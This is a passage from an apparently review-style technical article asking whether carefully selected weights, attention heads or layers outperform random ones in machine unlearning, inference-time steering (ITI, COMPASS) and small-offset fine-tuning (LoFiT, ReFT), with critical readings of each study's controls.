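The formula doesn't support that reading. The index would be 1 if every class had the same mask and 0 if the masks were unrelated, so a low value means that masks for different classes have little in common. At $J = 0.397$, two masks share about 57% of their weights, compared with 50% by chance. The differences between masks could reflect something about each class or noise in the ranking of millions of small gradients. Comparing masks computed from two halves of the same class's images would distinguish these explanations, but Habbati and colleagues compared masks only with those from other classes, from retained images, and from the same images with scrambled labels. Masks computed with scrambled labels overlapped much more with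 the originals (0.67 and 0.73), which suggests that the images strongly influence the mask.

Another mask, based on average squared gradients, performed like SalUn's. But the two masks shared about 91% of their weights on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100, so this was hardly an independent test.

Habbati and colleagues limit their conclusion to class unlearning in ResNet-18 on these two datasets. They didn't test transformers, image generators or the forgetting of randomly chosen images, SalUn's main classification task. Other architectures may spread their gradients differently. They also say their results don't challenge SalUn's reported performance on output measures or in image generation, so the improvement in membership inference still lacks a random control.

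### When selected weights beat random ones

Choosing the right weights has helped when the unlearning method erases those weights' values. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2025) score each weight by its value multiplied by its gradient on the data to forget. Their method, DEL, resets the most critical weights and then trains only those on the data to keep. Using this reset-and-retrain procedure, they found that masks chosen by three selection rules, including SalUn's, led to better forgetting than random masks, with slightly lower test accuracy. The random masks matched the selected ones layer by layer, so a better choice of layers can't explain the advantage. In that respect, their control was stricter than that of Habbati and colleagues, who drew their random mask from the whole network.

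The two results are compatible. Chang and colleagues' point about switching neurons off also applies to resets. A random reset may miss the weights that matter, whereas SalUn's training can adjust whichever weights are available. The studies also measured success differently, with Habbati and colleagues mostly looking for traces of the class in the model's features. Adding noise to weights gave a result in between. In *Machine unlearning through fine-grained model parameters perturbation* (2024), adding noise to top-ranked weights or to random ones left similar accuracy on the retained data, but the random version forgot less consistently.

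How well a mask works probably also depends on what the model has to forget. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* that image classifiers often memorize an individual example in only about five neurons or channels. A whole class, such as cats, is likely to depend on features that the model also uses for dogs and deer, which leaves fewer class-specific weights for a mask to isolate.

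The same overlap can cause side effects when the model forgets individual images. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends DEL to account for the retained images. One version subtracts a weight's importance for retained data from its importance for forgotten data. A weight that scores 0.8 for forgetting and 0.7 for retention gets 0.1, so it ranks below a weight that scores 0.5 and 0.1, which gets 0.4. In 11 settings with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the extended method consistently did less damage to the retained images most similar to the forgotten ones than the rule based only on importance for forgotten data. This shows a gain over another selection rule, but not over a random mask.

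It isn't settled whether a model's most important weights are the right ones to reset. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, studied models that several parties train together without sharing their data. They reset redundant weights instead, on the theory that these hold what is unique to one party's data, and the results closely matched those of retraining without that party.

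## Steering truthfulness through selected attention heads

In image classifiers, choosing the right weights helped when the method reset them but made little difference when it trained them. Steering experiments on attention heads show a similar pattern. A fixed vector works better at selected heads than at random ones, but when researchers train the edit for its location, random heads work about as well as selected ones.

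Much of this research starts from ITI, a method that Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to make a language model answer more truthfully without changing its weights. A model's activations often differ between true and false answers, even when the model goes on to give a false one. ITI selects the attention heads where this difference is clearest and shifts their activations in the direction associated with true answers.

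### How Inference-Time Intervention works

1. Run the model on questions followed by true or false answers, and save the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a separate probe on each head's outputs to tell the true answers from the false ones.
3. Rank the heads by how accurate their probes are on held-out examples, and keep the top $K$.
4. For each of these heads, subtract its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $\theta$. Also measure $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction.
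5. While the model writes an answer, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the head's output at every token, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

An attention block multiplies each head's output by that head's own matrix and adds the results to the residual stream. If $o_{\ell,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, $W_{\ell,j}$ is its matrix and $S$ is the set of selected heads, the block now adds

$$\sum_j W_{\ell,j}\,o_{\ell,j} \;+\; \alpha\sum_{j\in S}\sigma_{\ell,j}\,W_{\ell,j}\,\theta_{\ell,j}.$$

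If a head's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 along its direction, ITI with $\alpha = 15$ moves every output by 3 units. The second sum doesn't depend on the prompt, so ITI adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token. The choice of heads therefore determines which layers receive a vector and what that vector is.

Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Steering every head did not make answers more truthful than steering only the selected ones. They also tried random directions, which tests whether the vector matters but not the choice of heads.

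### Random heads with fixed vectors

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the choice of heads in Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each. They compared the 16 heads with the most accurate probes to 16 random sets of 16 heads. For each random head, they computed a mean-difference vector as ITI does, and they tried a range of strengths.

The main score multiplies average truthfulness by average informativeness, both judged by fine-tuned GPT models. It includes informativeness because a model could avoid every falsehood by refusing to answer. Steering the selected heads produced much higher scores than steering random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Ranking alone would give a p-value of 1/17 if one selected set beat 16 random sets, so such a small value must reflect the size of the gap. The random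 heads came from the whole model rather than from the same layers as the selected ones, so part of the gap could be due to layer depth.

ITI passed this matched comparison, which many claims about localization lack. But Wang and Veitch saw a possible flaw in ITI's use of the same activations to choose the heads and to build the vectors. In a head whose probe is inaccurate, true and false answers produce similar outputs, so the difference between their averages is mostly noise. Steering might fail there because the vector is bad, even if a better vector at the same head would work.

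### Finding the best edit for a set of heads

To separate the location from the quality of the vector, Wang and Veitch trained the edit. They paired true and false answers to the same TruthfulQA questions, which gave 6,560 training pairs, and used IPO, a loss designed for learning from preferences. For a question $x$ with true answer $y^+$ and false answer $y^-$, training minimizes

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2,$$

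where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\pi$ the edited model's. The loss is zero when the edit has multiplied the odds of the true answer over the false one by $e^{1/(2\tau)}$. Wang and Veitch tried values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5, which correspond to factors from about 148 down to 2.7. Because the loss also penalizes overshooting, it gives the model no reason to keep pushing the answers apart.

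They first applied this loss to the output matrices of all the attention blocks, using rank-1 LoRA. The resulting model was almost perfectly truthful and informative, far better than ITI's best result. ITI had gained nothing from steering all the heads because its vectors were limited.

Next they confined the edit to chosen heads. A rank-1 update already resembles steering, since it adds one direction to the residual stream by a varying amount. They rewrote it so that the attention block in layer $\ell$ adds an extra

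$$\langle a_\ell, o_\ell\rangle\sum_{j\in S}W_{\ell,j}\,b_{\ell,j}.$$

Here $o_\ell$ lists the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $a_\ell$ and $b_{\ell,j}$ are learned. The vector $b_{\ell,j}$ replaces ITI's $\sigma\theta$, and the product $\langle a_\ell, o_\ell\rangle$ replaces the strength $\alpha$, so the strength of the edit can vary by prompt. Setting $b_{\ell,j}$ to zero for every head outside $S$ makes the edit local.

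With this edit, the 16 probe-selected heads did about as well as training all the heads. But random sets of 16 heads often did just as well, so this result is not strong evidence that the selected heads control truthfulness. The same random sets had failed with ITI's vectors. Since the heads were the same in both experiments, ITI's advantage at the selected heads must have come largely from having better vectors there.

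### When one head is enough

Any sixteen heads might work because editing that many gives so much freedom. Wang and Veitch therefore picked 24 heads at random and trained a separate edit at each. Five of these single-head edits matched the model trained at all heads, and none of those five heads had a particularly accurate probe.

If the sample is representative, about 200 of Alpaca's 1,024 heads would each be sufficient on their own, although with only 24 tested, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 430. If a fifth of heads are sufficient, that would also explain the earlier result, because a random set of 16 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time, and training could leave the rest unchanged.

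However, 19 of the 24 heads fell short, so location still mattered when the edit was limited to one head. The sample doesn't show whether heads with accurate probes succeed more often than one in five. Testing the top 24 heads by probe accuracy in the same way would show whether the ranking is useful for a trained edit.

The selected heads still had a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of answers. This advantage was smaller than with ITI's vectors. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may be special for what the model "knows", even if not for what it writes. A model can rank a true answer above a false one and still write neither, because another answer is more probable than both.

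Multiple-choice results need extra care when the model answers with a label such as A or B. In an ITI-style experiment, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) changed which answer each label stood for between building the vector and testing it. Steering pushed the model more towards the old label than towards the intended meaning. TruthfulQA's score compares the wording of whole answers, so it shouldn't have this particular problem.

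### Objections to the optimal-edit argument

Wang and Veitch studied one 7-billion-parameter model and one dataset. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA may also be unusually easy to induce, because many of its questions invite a misconception and a general shift towards scepticism could raise the score. Many parts of a model might be able to produce such a shift. A behaviour that depends on particular information, like the facts in the unlearning experiments, might be harder to change by steering a random head.

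A stronger objection is that the edit is local only in where it writes. Wang and Veitch restricted $b_{\ell,j}$ to the chosen heads but not $a_\ell$, so an edit at one head writes through that head alone but reads the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer. In Alpaca-7B, $a_\ell$ has 4,096 trainable parameters and $b_{\ell,j}$ only 128. If a neighbouring head carries the information about truth, an edit at a random head can use it. The experiment shows that many heads are good places to write from, but not whether the information the edit reads is equally widespread.

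Wang and Veitch note that the strength could be constant instead, but they chose the flexible version to get closer to the best possible edit. With a constant strength, the edit would be a trained version of ITI's fixed vector and couldn't use information from neighbouring heads. Other methods train fixed offsets at selected heads, and these are a fairer test of the choice of head when an engineer wants a simple intervention.

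The evidence on side effects is also incomplete. Informativeness on the same questions shows that the edited model still answers them, but doesn't measure whether it can still do arithmetic or write code. Steering random heads might make the model as truthful as steering selected ones, but do more damage to its other abilities.

The inference that Wang and Veitch set out to test still fails. If editing random heads also makes a model more truthful, the success of editing selected heads can't show that truthfulness is located in them. In practice, selecting heads by probe accuracy is worthwhile for ITI's fixed vectors, but training the edit on the same labelled answers can give much better results, apparently without needing to select heads so carefully.

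Strong interventions can also work at random heads in models that handle images. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) forces heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four. This could steer the answer even when the heads were random, so the study always compares a selected set with random sets.

### Why accurate probes are a weak guide

Ranking heads by probe accuracy is most useful when a few heads stand out, which is often not the case. *LocUS* (2026), which proposes a different way to select heads, found high probe accuracy spread widely across heads and layers. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) searched the 960 heads of DeepSeek-7B-Chat for information about whether an answer is correct. No single head explained 10% of the variation, and 526 heads were needed to account for 80% of the total signal. When information is this widespread,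 small differences in accuracy determine which heads are selected.

A head may be a poor place to steer even if a probe on its activations is very accurate, because later parts of the model may not use the information the probe detects. Several studies from 2026 therefore choose heads by their expected or measured effect on the output.

### Choosing heads by their effect on the next token

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) steer models towards correct answers in mathematics. They ask a model for answers without explanations and sort the questions by whether it got them right. For each head, they compute the mean-difference direction between the two groups at the last token of the prompt. They then add this direction as ITI does, and only their rule for selecting heads is new.

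That rule uses the first token of each answer. For every token in the vocabulary, they take the share of correct answers that begin with it minus the share of incorrect ones. Call this list of differences $\Delta p$. If "To" opened 40% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones (invented figures), its entry would be 0.3. A head's score is

$$s_{\ell,j}=\Delta p^\top\, W_U\, W_{\ell,j}\,\sigma_{\ell,j}\,\theta_{\ell,j},$$

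where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a raw score for each token. The score estimates how far steering this head would raise the tokens that tend to open correct answers. It needs no extra run of the model, but it ignores everything that later layers do to the vector. Dutta and colleagues found it unreliable for comparing heads in distant layers, so they consider only a band of layers near the end of the model and steer the eight highest-scoring heads there. They choose the band and the strength on 300 separate problems.

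The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, a harder set. The ITI column shows the results of steering the eight heads that best decode correctness.

| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | ITI heads | COMPASS heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
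| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma4-12B, MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

Elsewhere Dutta and colleagues report an unsteered accuracy of 40.8% for Llama on MATH-500, which makes the drop to 23.6% slightly smaller. With either baseline, steering the most decodable heads did serious harm in most of these cases, while steering the COMPASS heads helped in all of them.

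The contrast is weaker evidence about the choice of heads than it seems. Dutta and colleagues tried ITI at strengths from 8 to 32 and reported its best result, 23.6%. That is below Llama's original accuracy, which a strength of zero would have preserved, so every strength they tried was too high for those heads. ITI could also pick heads from any layer, while COMPASS used only late ones. A fairer test would steer the most decodable heads in the same late layers and include weaker strengths.

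Dutta and colleagues ran a random-head control on MATH-500 with Llama. Steering eight random heads from the same band, each along its own correctness direction, reached 41.1%, compared with 45.0% for the selected heads and 40.8% for the unsteered model. Steering the selected heads along random directions gave 39.7%. Because the random heads came from the same band, depth can't explain the difference, so this control is better matched than Wang and Veitch's. But the gap of 3.9 points is only about 20 problems out of 500. Dutta and colleagues also held only $\alpha$ and the number of heads constant here, whereas they equalized the total push when they compared bands. The selection score is higher for heads whose vectors are long once they reach the residual stream, so the selected heads probably gave the model a bigger push.

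On GSM8K, steering only the top-scoring head raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, more than half of the gain from steering all eight. Reversing the direction at the selected heads lowered accuracy to 46.8%. The same heads and strengths, without adjustment, also raised Llama's accuracy on altered versions of the GSM8K problems from 60.4% to 71.1%.

The steering may simply change how the model begins its answer. Correct answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total", and in the examples that Dutta and colleagues show, the steered model begins that way and then works through the problem. Their prompt had told Qwen3-4B not to show its working, so some of its gain came from ignoring that instruction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did about as well as steering or slightly better on GSM8K, with 83.4% for Llama and 92.3% for Qwen3-4B, though it produced longer answers. Starting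 the model's answer with "To" would show whether the choice of heads adds anything beyond a better opening, but they don't report trying this.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score for a different intervention, intended to make models follow a system prompt when a user's request conflicts with it. For each prompt, the method selects the heads through which the user's text contributes more to the next token than the system prompt does. In those heads, it amplifies the stored vectors for the system prompt and weakens those for the user's text. It computes the scores in a single pass over the prompt, whereas an earlier method, PASTA, tries steering each head on separate examples. On a benchmark of such conflicts, the edit raised the share of answers that followed the system prompt from below 18% to between 70% and 92% in three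 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Those gains are relative to the unedited models, so they don't show how much the choice of heads contributed. Because the method rescales what a head already carries instead of adding a new vector, it has less chance of working in a head that carries nothing relevant.

### Probes against ablation in code generation

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared the two ways of choosing heads more directly. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct away from five kinds of security weakness in the code it wrote. For each weakness, they ranked heads once by probe accuracy and once by how much ablating a head reduced the model's preference for safe over vulnerable code. They then added the same type of mean-difference vector at the top heads from either ranking.

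The two rankings were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.072 and 0.023. The head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy, depending on the weakness. However, Yan and Yao ablated only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, a quarter of the model's heads. This preselection makes a weak correlation more likely than it would be across all heads, and it means that their "causal" heads were first selected by probe accuracy.

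The table shows the percentage of programs with the weakness and the percentage that worked correctly.

| Weakness | Vulnerable: unsteered | Probe heads | Causal heads | Correct: unsteered | Probe heads | Causal heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 34.3 | 27.1 | 72.9 | 77.1 | 54.3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 52.9 | 17.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 9.8 |
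| Certificate checks | 5.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 55.2 | 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 | 58.8 | 70.6 | 54.9 |

Steering the causal heads left fewer vulnerabilities than steering the probe heads for all five weaknesses, but it also produced fewer working programs for four of them. On Yan and Yao's joint score, which combines the two outcomes, the probe heads did better on three weaknesses and the causal heads on two. Steering the causal heads had a stronger effect on the targeted behaviour, but much of that effect extended to the rest of the code.

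Some of the difference may come from the settings. Yan and Yao tried several strengths and numbers of heads on the test questions themselves, then reported the setting with the best joint score. For cross-site scripting, that meant a strength of 1 for the probe heads and 2 for the causal heads, so steering the probe heads may have had little effect because it was weaker. Most rows also use only 51 questions, so a single program changes the score by about two points.

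Yan and Yao say that intervening on random heads had no effect, as they expected, but they give no figures. They reason that a random set would rarely include any of the few causal heads. Wang and Veitch's results show why this reasoning isn't enough: a head can be a good place to intervene even if nothing distinguished it in the original model.

### When no head works

Steering a model's attention heads sometimes doesn't help, however they are chosen, even when information is easy to read from them. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle about combining six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its search, including where it gives up on a path and goes back. Probes could predict whether its final answer would be right, and by the end of the search they ranked a successful attempt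 above a failed one about 94% of the time.

Steering along these directions gave no consistent improvement. On 512 test problems, steering the heads that best separated right from wrong did no better than steering random heads. In one of the better results, on 256 problems, steering corrected five answers and made four correct ones wrong. Nwadike and colleagues also trained fixed vectors directly to make the correct final answer more likely, much as Wang and Veitch had trained their edits, but these vectors didn't reliably help when the model had to write a new solution.

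A better selection rule couldn't have rescued these experiments, because even the trained vectors didn't work at any location. Wang and Veitch's edits could vary with the prompt, while these vectors were fixed, which may account for part of the difference. The behaviour also matters, because a fixed vector can make a model more sceptical or get it to show its working, but it can't specify which two numbers to multiply. The models in *COMPASS* had been answering without any working, so they could improve just by starting to write some, whereas Nwadike and colleagues' model already did.

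## Training small offsets at selected attention heads

Wang and Veitch's trained edit could read from every head in a layer and change its strength with the prompt, which may be why it worked at so many random heads. A less flexible edit might depend more on its location. In *LOFIT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) trained such an edit, consisting of a fixed vector (or offset) for each of a few attention heads.

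LoFiT lies between steering and fine-tuning. Like Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), it adds vectors to attention heads, but it learns those vectors by training on the task.

### How LoFiT chooses its heads

LoFiT begins with a trial round of training. For each head $j$ in layer $\ell$, with output $o_{\ell,j}$, it learns a list of scaling factors $A_{\ell,j}$ and replaces the output with

$$(1 + A_{\ell,j}) \odot o_{\ell,j},$$

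where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A factor of 0.2 makes an entry 20% larger, and a factor of 0 leaves it unchanged. LoFiT trains the factors of all heads together, with a penalty that pushes them towards zero, and keeps the heads whose factors have the largest norm $\lVert A_{\ell,j}\rVert$.

It then discards the scaling factors and uses the same examples to train an offset at each chosen head. In Llama 2-7B, an offset has 128 entries and the residual stream has 4,096, so an offset at one head can change the stream in only a small share of the possible directions.

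A large norm means that rescaling the head helped lower the training loss. It doesn't establish the head's causal role in the original model, because LoFiT never patches or ablates heads there. A head that matters a great deal to the original model could need no rescaling, and amplifying one that matters little could still help. If training LoFiT's heads works better than training random ones, that shows a trial training run can find good heads to train, which is a weaker claim than saying interpretability can find them.

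### Selected heads against random heads

Yin and colleagues tested three models on three tasks, with at most 326 training examples each. The tasks were multiple-choice TruthfulQA; MQuAKE, which asks the model to imagine a changed fact and reason from it; and CLUTRR, which asks how two characters in a story about a family are related. They trained offsets at about 3% of the heads (16 in Gemma-7B, 32 in Llama 2-7B and 48 in Llama 2-13B) and varied the rule for choosing them. One alternative was to choose heads by probe accuracy, as ITI does. Another was to train offsets at every head and keep the heads with the largest offsets.

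The table shows accuracy in percent. The first two result columns involve no training, and the last four differ only in where the offsets were placed.

| Model and task | Unmodified | ITI | Random heads | Largest offsets | Probe heads | LoFiT heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, TruthfulQA | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemma-7B, MQuAKE | 23.3 | 49.5 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
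| Gemma-7B, CLUTRR | 60.2 | 67.3 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2-7B, TruthfulQA | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 52.3 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-7B, MQuAKE | 18.9 | 34.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2-7B, CLUTRR | 64.7 | 68.2 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama 2-13B, TruthfulQA | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 40.1 | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| Llama 2-13B, MQuAKE | 25.4 | 40.3 | 67.1 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| Llama 2-13B, CLUTRR | 64.7 | 72.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 89.7 |
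| Average | 38.5 | 47.6 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 71.9 | 73.4 |

Training offsets at random heads raised the average by 31 points, and choosing the heads with LoFiT added another 4. With heads chosen by probe accuracy in both cases, trained offsets scored 24 points higher than ITI's calculated vectors.

The benefit of selecting heads depended on the task. LoFiT's heads beat random ones by an average of 6.4 points on TruthfulQA and 4.9 on MQuAKE, where the gap reached 9.1 points in Llama 2-13B. On CLUTRR the average gap was only 0.5 points, random heads did better than LoFiT's in Llama 2-13B, and the probe heads did worse than random ones in all three models. When Yin and colleagues converted some of the CLUTRR offsets into the words they promote, the top words included "father", "uncle" and "sister". If much of the improvement on CLUTRR comes from making such words more likely, many heads could probably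 produce it.

Selecting heads by a poor rule can be worse than selecting them at random. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2-13B scored 14 points lower when the heads with the largest offsets were selected than when heads were selected at random. Yin and colleagues suggest that selecting heads by their scaling factors is safer because these factors can only amplify or suppress a head's existing output, which may reduce overfitting.

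### How solid is the four-point gap?

LoFiT's heads beat random heads in eight of the nine comparisons. If the two were equally good and the comparisons independent, that would happen about 2% of the time. But the comparisons aren't independent, because they share tasks and model families, and some of the gaps are tiny. The CLUTRR test has 450 questions, so the one-point win for random heads is a difference of four or five answers. MQuAKE has 864 questions, and a nine-point gap there is much too large to come from the choice of questions.

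The choice of random heads is a bigger source of uncertainty. The LoFiT scores are averages over two random seeds, and the comparison doesn't report how much scores vary between different random sets of heads. Another set could raise or lower the scores in the random column by several points.

The learning rate may also give LoFiT's heads an advantage over random heads. Yin and colleagues list one rate for each model and task, with no separate rate for random heads. If both used the same rate, the random heads could have been undertrained. Random locations can need a higher rate, as they did in Lee and colleagues' unlearning experiments.

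Depth is a less likely explanation. LoFiT's heads cluster in neighbouring layers, while random heads are spread out. Yin and colleagues also tried drawing equal numbers of heads from every layer and drawing more from important layers. Both methods did worse than drawing from the whole model, though neither exactly matched the layers of LoFiT's heads.

Training more heads can help as much as choosing them well. When LoFiT trained 48 heads in Gemma-7B instead of 16, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.7% on MQuAKE and from 86.7% to 91.2% on CLUTRR. In a separate test on both tasks, accuracy levelled off once LoFiT used 10–20% of the heads.

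### Heads chosen for another task

Yin and colleagues tested whether the best heads to train depend on the task by training offsets for one task at the heads LoFiT had chosen for another. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, heads chosen for another task did consistently worse than the task's own heads in all three models, by as much as 10 points on TruthfulQA. In Llama 2-13B, they sometimes did worse on TruthfulQA than randomly chosen heads. On CLUTRR, it made little difference which task the heads were chosen for.

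Repeating the selection procedure with a different seed gave roughly the same heads, while the sets for different tasks had less than a third of their heads in common. Together, these results are better evidence that the locations are task-specific than the random control alone. However, Yin and colleagues' significance test compares scores question by question, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

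### LoFiT against LoRA

With 10% of the heads, LoFiT averaged 75.2% over the three models on these tasks, compared with 74.9% for LoRA. Yin and colleagues say LoFiT uses 20 to 200 times fewer parameters than other methods, but by their own counts it uses about 260 to 340 times fewer than LoRA (12,000 against 4.19 million in Llama 2-7B). Including the scaling factors from the trial round, LoFiT still trains about 3% as many parameters as LoRA. On four other datasets, covering commonsense, reading and arithmetic, LoRA scored 1.3 points higher in both Llama models.

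The figure of 20 refers to RED, which trains scaling factors and offsets at every head. RED is therefore close to an unrestricted baseline for LoFiT, and RED averaged 74.7%. Restricting the offsets to a tenth of the heads did not reduce accuracy but barely improved it.

Choosing which heads to train may have reduced side effects. After training on TruthfulQA, Llama 2-7B-Chat averaged 60.5% on three unrelated question sets with LoFiT, 58.8% with LoRA and 57.9% with RED, compared with 60.0% before training. This comparison did not test LoFiT on randomly chosen heads, so its advantage could come from training so few parameters rather than from the choice of heads.

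LoFiT has done less well with other data and settings. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 200 examples per task. LoFiT raised accuracy on commonsense questions from 53.7% to 56.2% but lowered it on a broad knowledge test from 40.0% to 27.8%. These figures are averages over five hyperparameter settings, which lowers the scores of methods that need careful tuning. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) reimplemented LoFiT for three Qwen2.5 models. LoFiT improved all three on a commonsense test, raising the smallest model's score from 50.8% to 72.6%.

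Lai and colleagues' own method gives every head a gate that can close during training, so the model learns the offsets and their locations together. It reached 70.6% and 47.0% on the same two tests. Removing the gates lowered performance, and three other learned selection rules did worse than the gates. These comparisons don't show whether the same number of randomly chosen heads would have done as well.

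### Later comparisons with random places

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) is a more flexible relative of LoFiT that usually edits the residual stream at chosen layers and tokens. It changes a vector $h$ to

$$h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The matrix $R$ defines a few directions in $h$, and the edit replaces the content along those directions with $Wh + b$, which depends on the input. $R$, $W$ and $b$ are learned, but engineers have to choose which layers and tokens to edit, which the survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists as a drawback.

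Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning*, automated the choice of which tokens to edit by using attention and gradients to find positions that hold or pass on a lot of information. They then trained Llama 2-7B on school maths problems with edits at those positions. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) trained LoRA weights at 28 of 112 heads in a model that handles images and text. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train one offset at a time in each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

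The table compares Sinii and colleagues' results with LoFiT's, in percent. For Sinii and colleagues, the random column shows the average over all layers and the selected column shows the best layer.

| Study | What it selected | Untrained | Random places | Selected places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Heads | 38.5 | 69.4 | 73.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Token positions | 14.6 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
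| *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* | Heads | 13.9 | 25.4 | 27.8 |
| Sinii and colleagues | One layer | 14.3 | 35.9 | 40.1 |

In each study, training at random places achieved between 70% and 89% of the gain from training at selected ones. The advantage of selection is well established in Huang and colleagues' study, where 11 random draws scored between 24.5% and 28.1% and every variant of the selection rule in the main comparison scored at least 29.6%.

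Importance may not explain this advantage. When the rule found more positions than needed, taking them in text order worked slightly better than taking the highest-scoring ones (29.6% against 28.7%). ReFT's usual choice, the first and last seven tokens, also beat every random draw, at 29.0%, though it trained twice as many parameters. Part of the benefit may come from editing similar positions in every problem, which a random draw doesn't do.

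Studies that train the weights of selected heads give broadly similar results. In *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training the half of the heads with the largest gradients generally worked better than training a random half, with some exceptions in a small Qwen model. *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that training two selected heads per block gave better results on new tasks than training two random heads or all 16, although training all 16 preserved general knowledge slightly better. Selection rules can fail here too, as in *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, where one alternative rule averaged 23.8%, below random heads.

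### When the layer matters for a trained offset

Sinii and colleagues trained a single offset at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a time and found that the choice of layer usually made little difference. Scores were between 35% and 40% for 25 of the 28 layers, compared with 42.9% for offsets at every layer and 43.8% for full fine-tuning. Two late layers reached only about 21%. The researchers traced these low scores to a normalization step in a later layer. A search for where the model's mathematical skill is located would have been unlikely to reveal this cause.

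The offset at the last layer reached 29.4%, mostly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt without the offset gave about three-quarters of the improvement. The heads that Dutta and colleagues steered in *COMPASS* may have worked similarly.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found that the choice of layer matters more when the edit is less flexible. They trained models to imitate versions of themselves already improved by reinforcement learning, changing one layer at a time. LoRA and full training of the layer worked at every depth. Fixed offsets worked in early and middle layers but poorly near the output, even though the gradients there were just as large.

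Cai and colleagues found that letting the offset's strength vary from token to token improved the results at all four late layers they tested, while a control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not. Their explanation is that later layers can turn a fixed offset at an early layer into different changes for different inputs, but an offset near the output has few layers after it. This is consistent with LoFiT's fixed offsets depending somewhat more on the choice of heads than Wang and Veitch's more flexible edits did.

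## Choosing the layer for a steering vector

Even a trained offset works better in some parts of a model than in others. Most steering vectors aren't trained, so nothing adapts them to later layers. Researchers compute them from the model's activations and usually add them to the whole residual stream at one layer. The main choices left are which layer to use and how strongly to apply the vector.

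### How the vector is built

The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts with pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. Both texts in a pair might ask "Do you plan your work carefully?", with "Yes" as the answer in one and "No" in the other. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at the last token of text $x$, the steering vector for that layer is

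$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\right],$$

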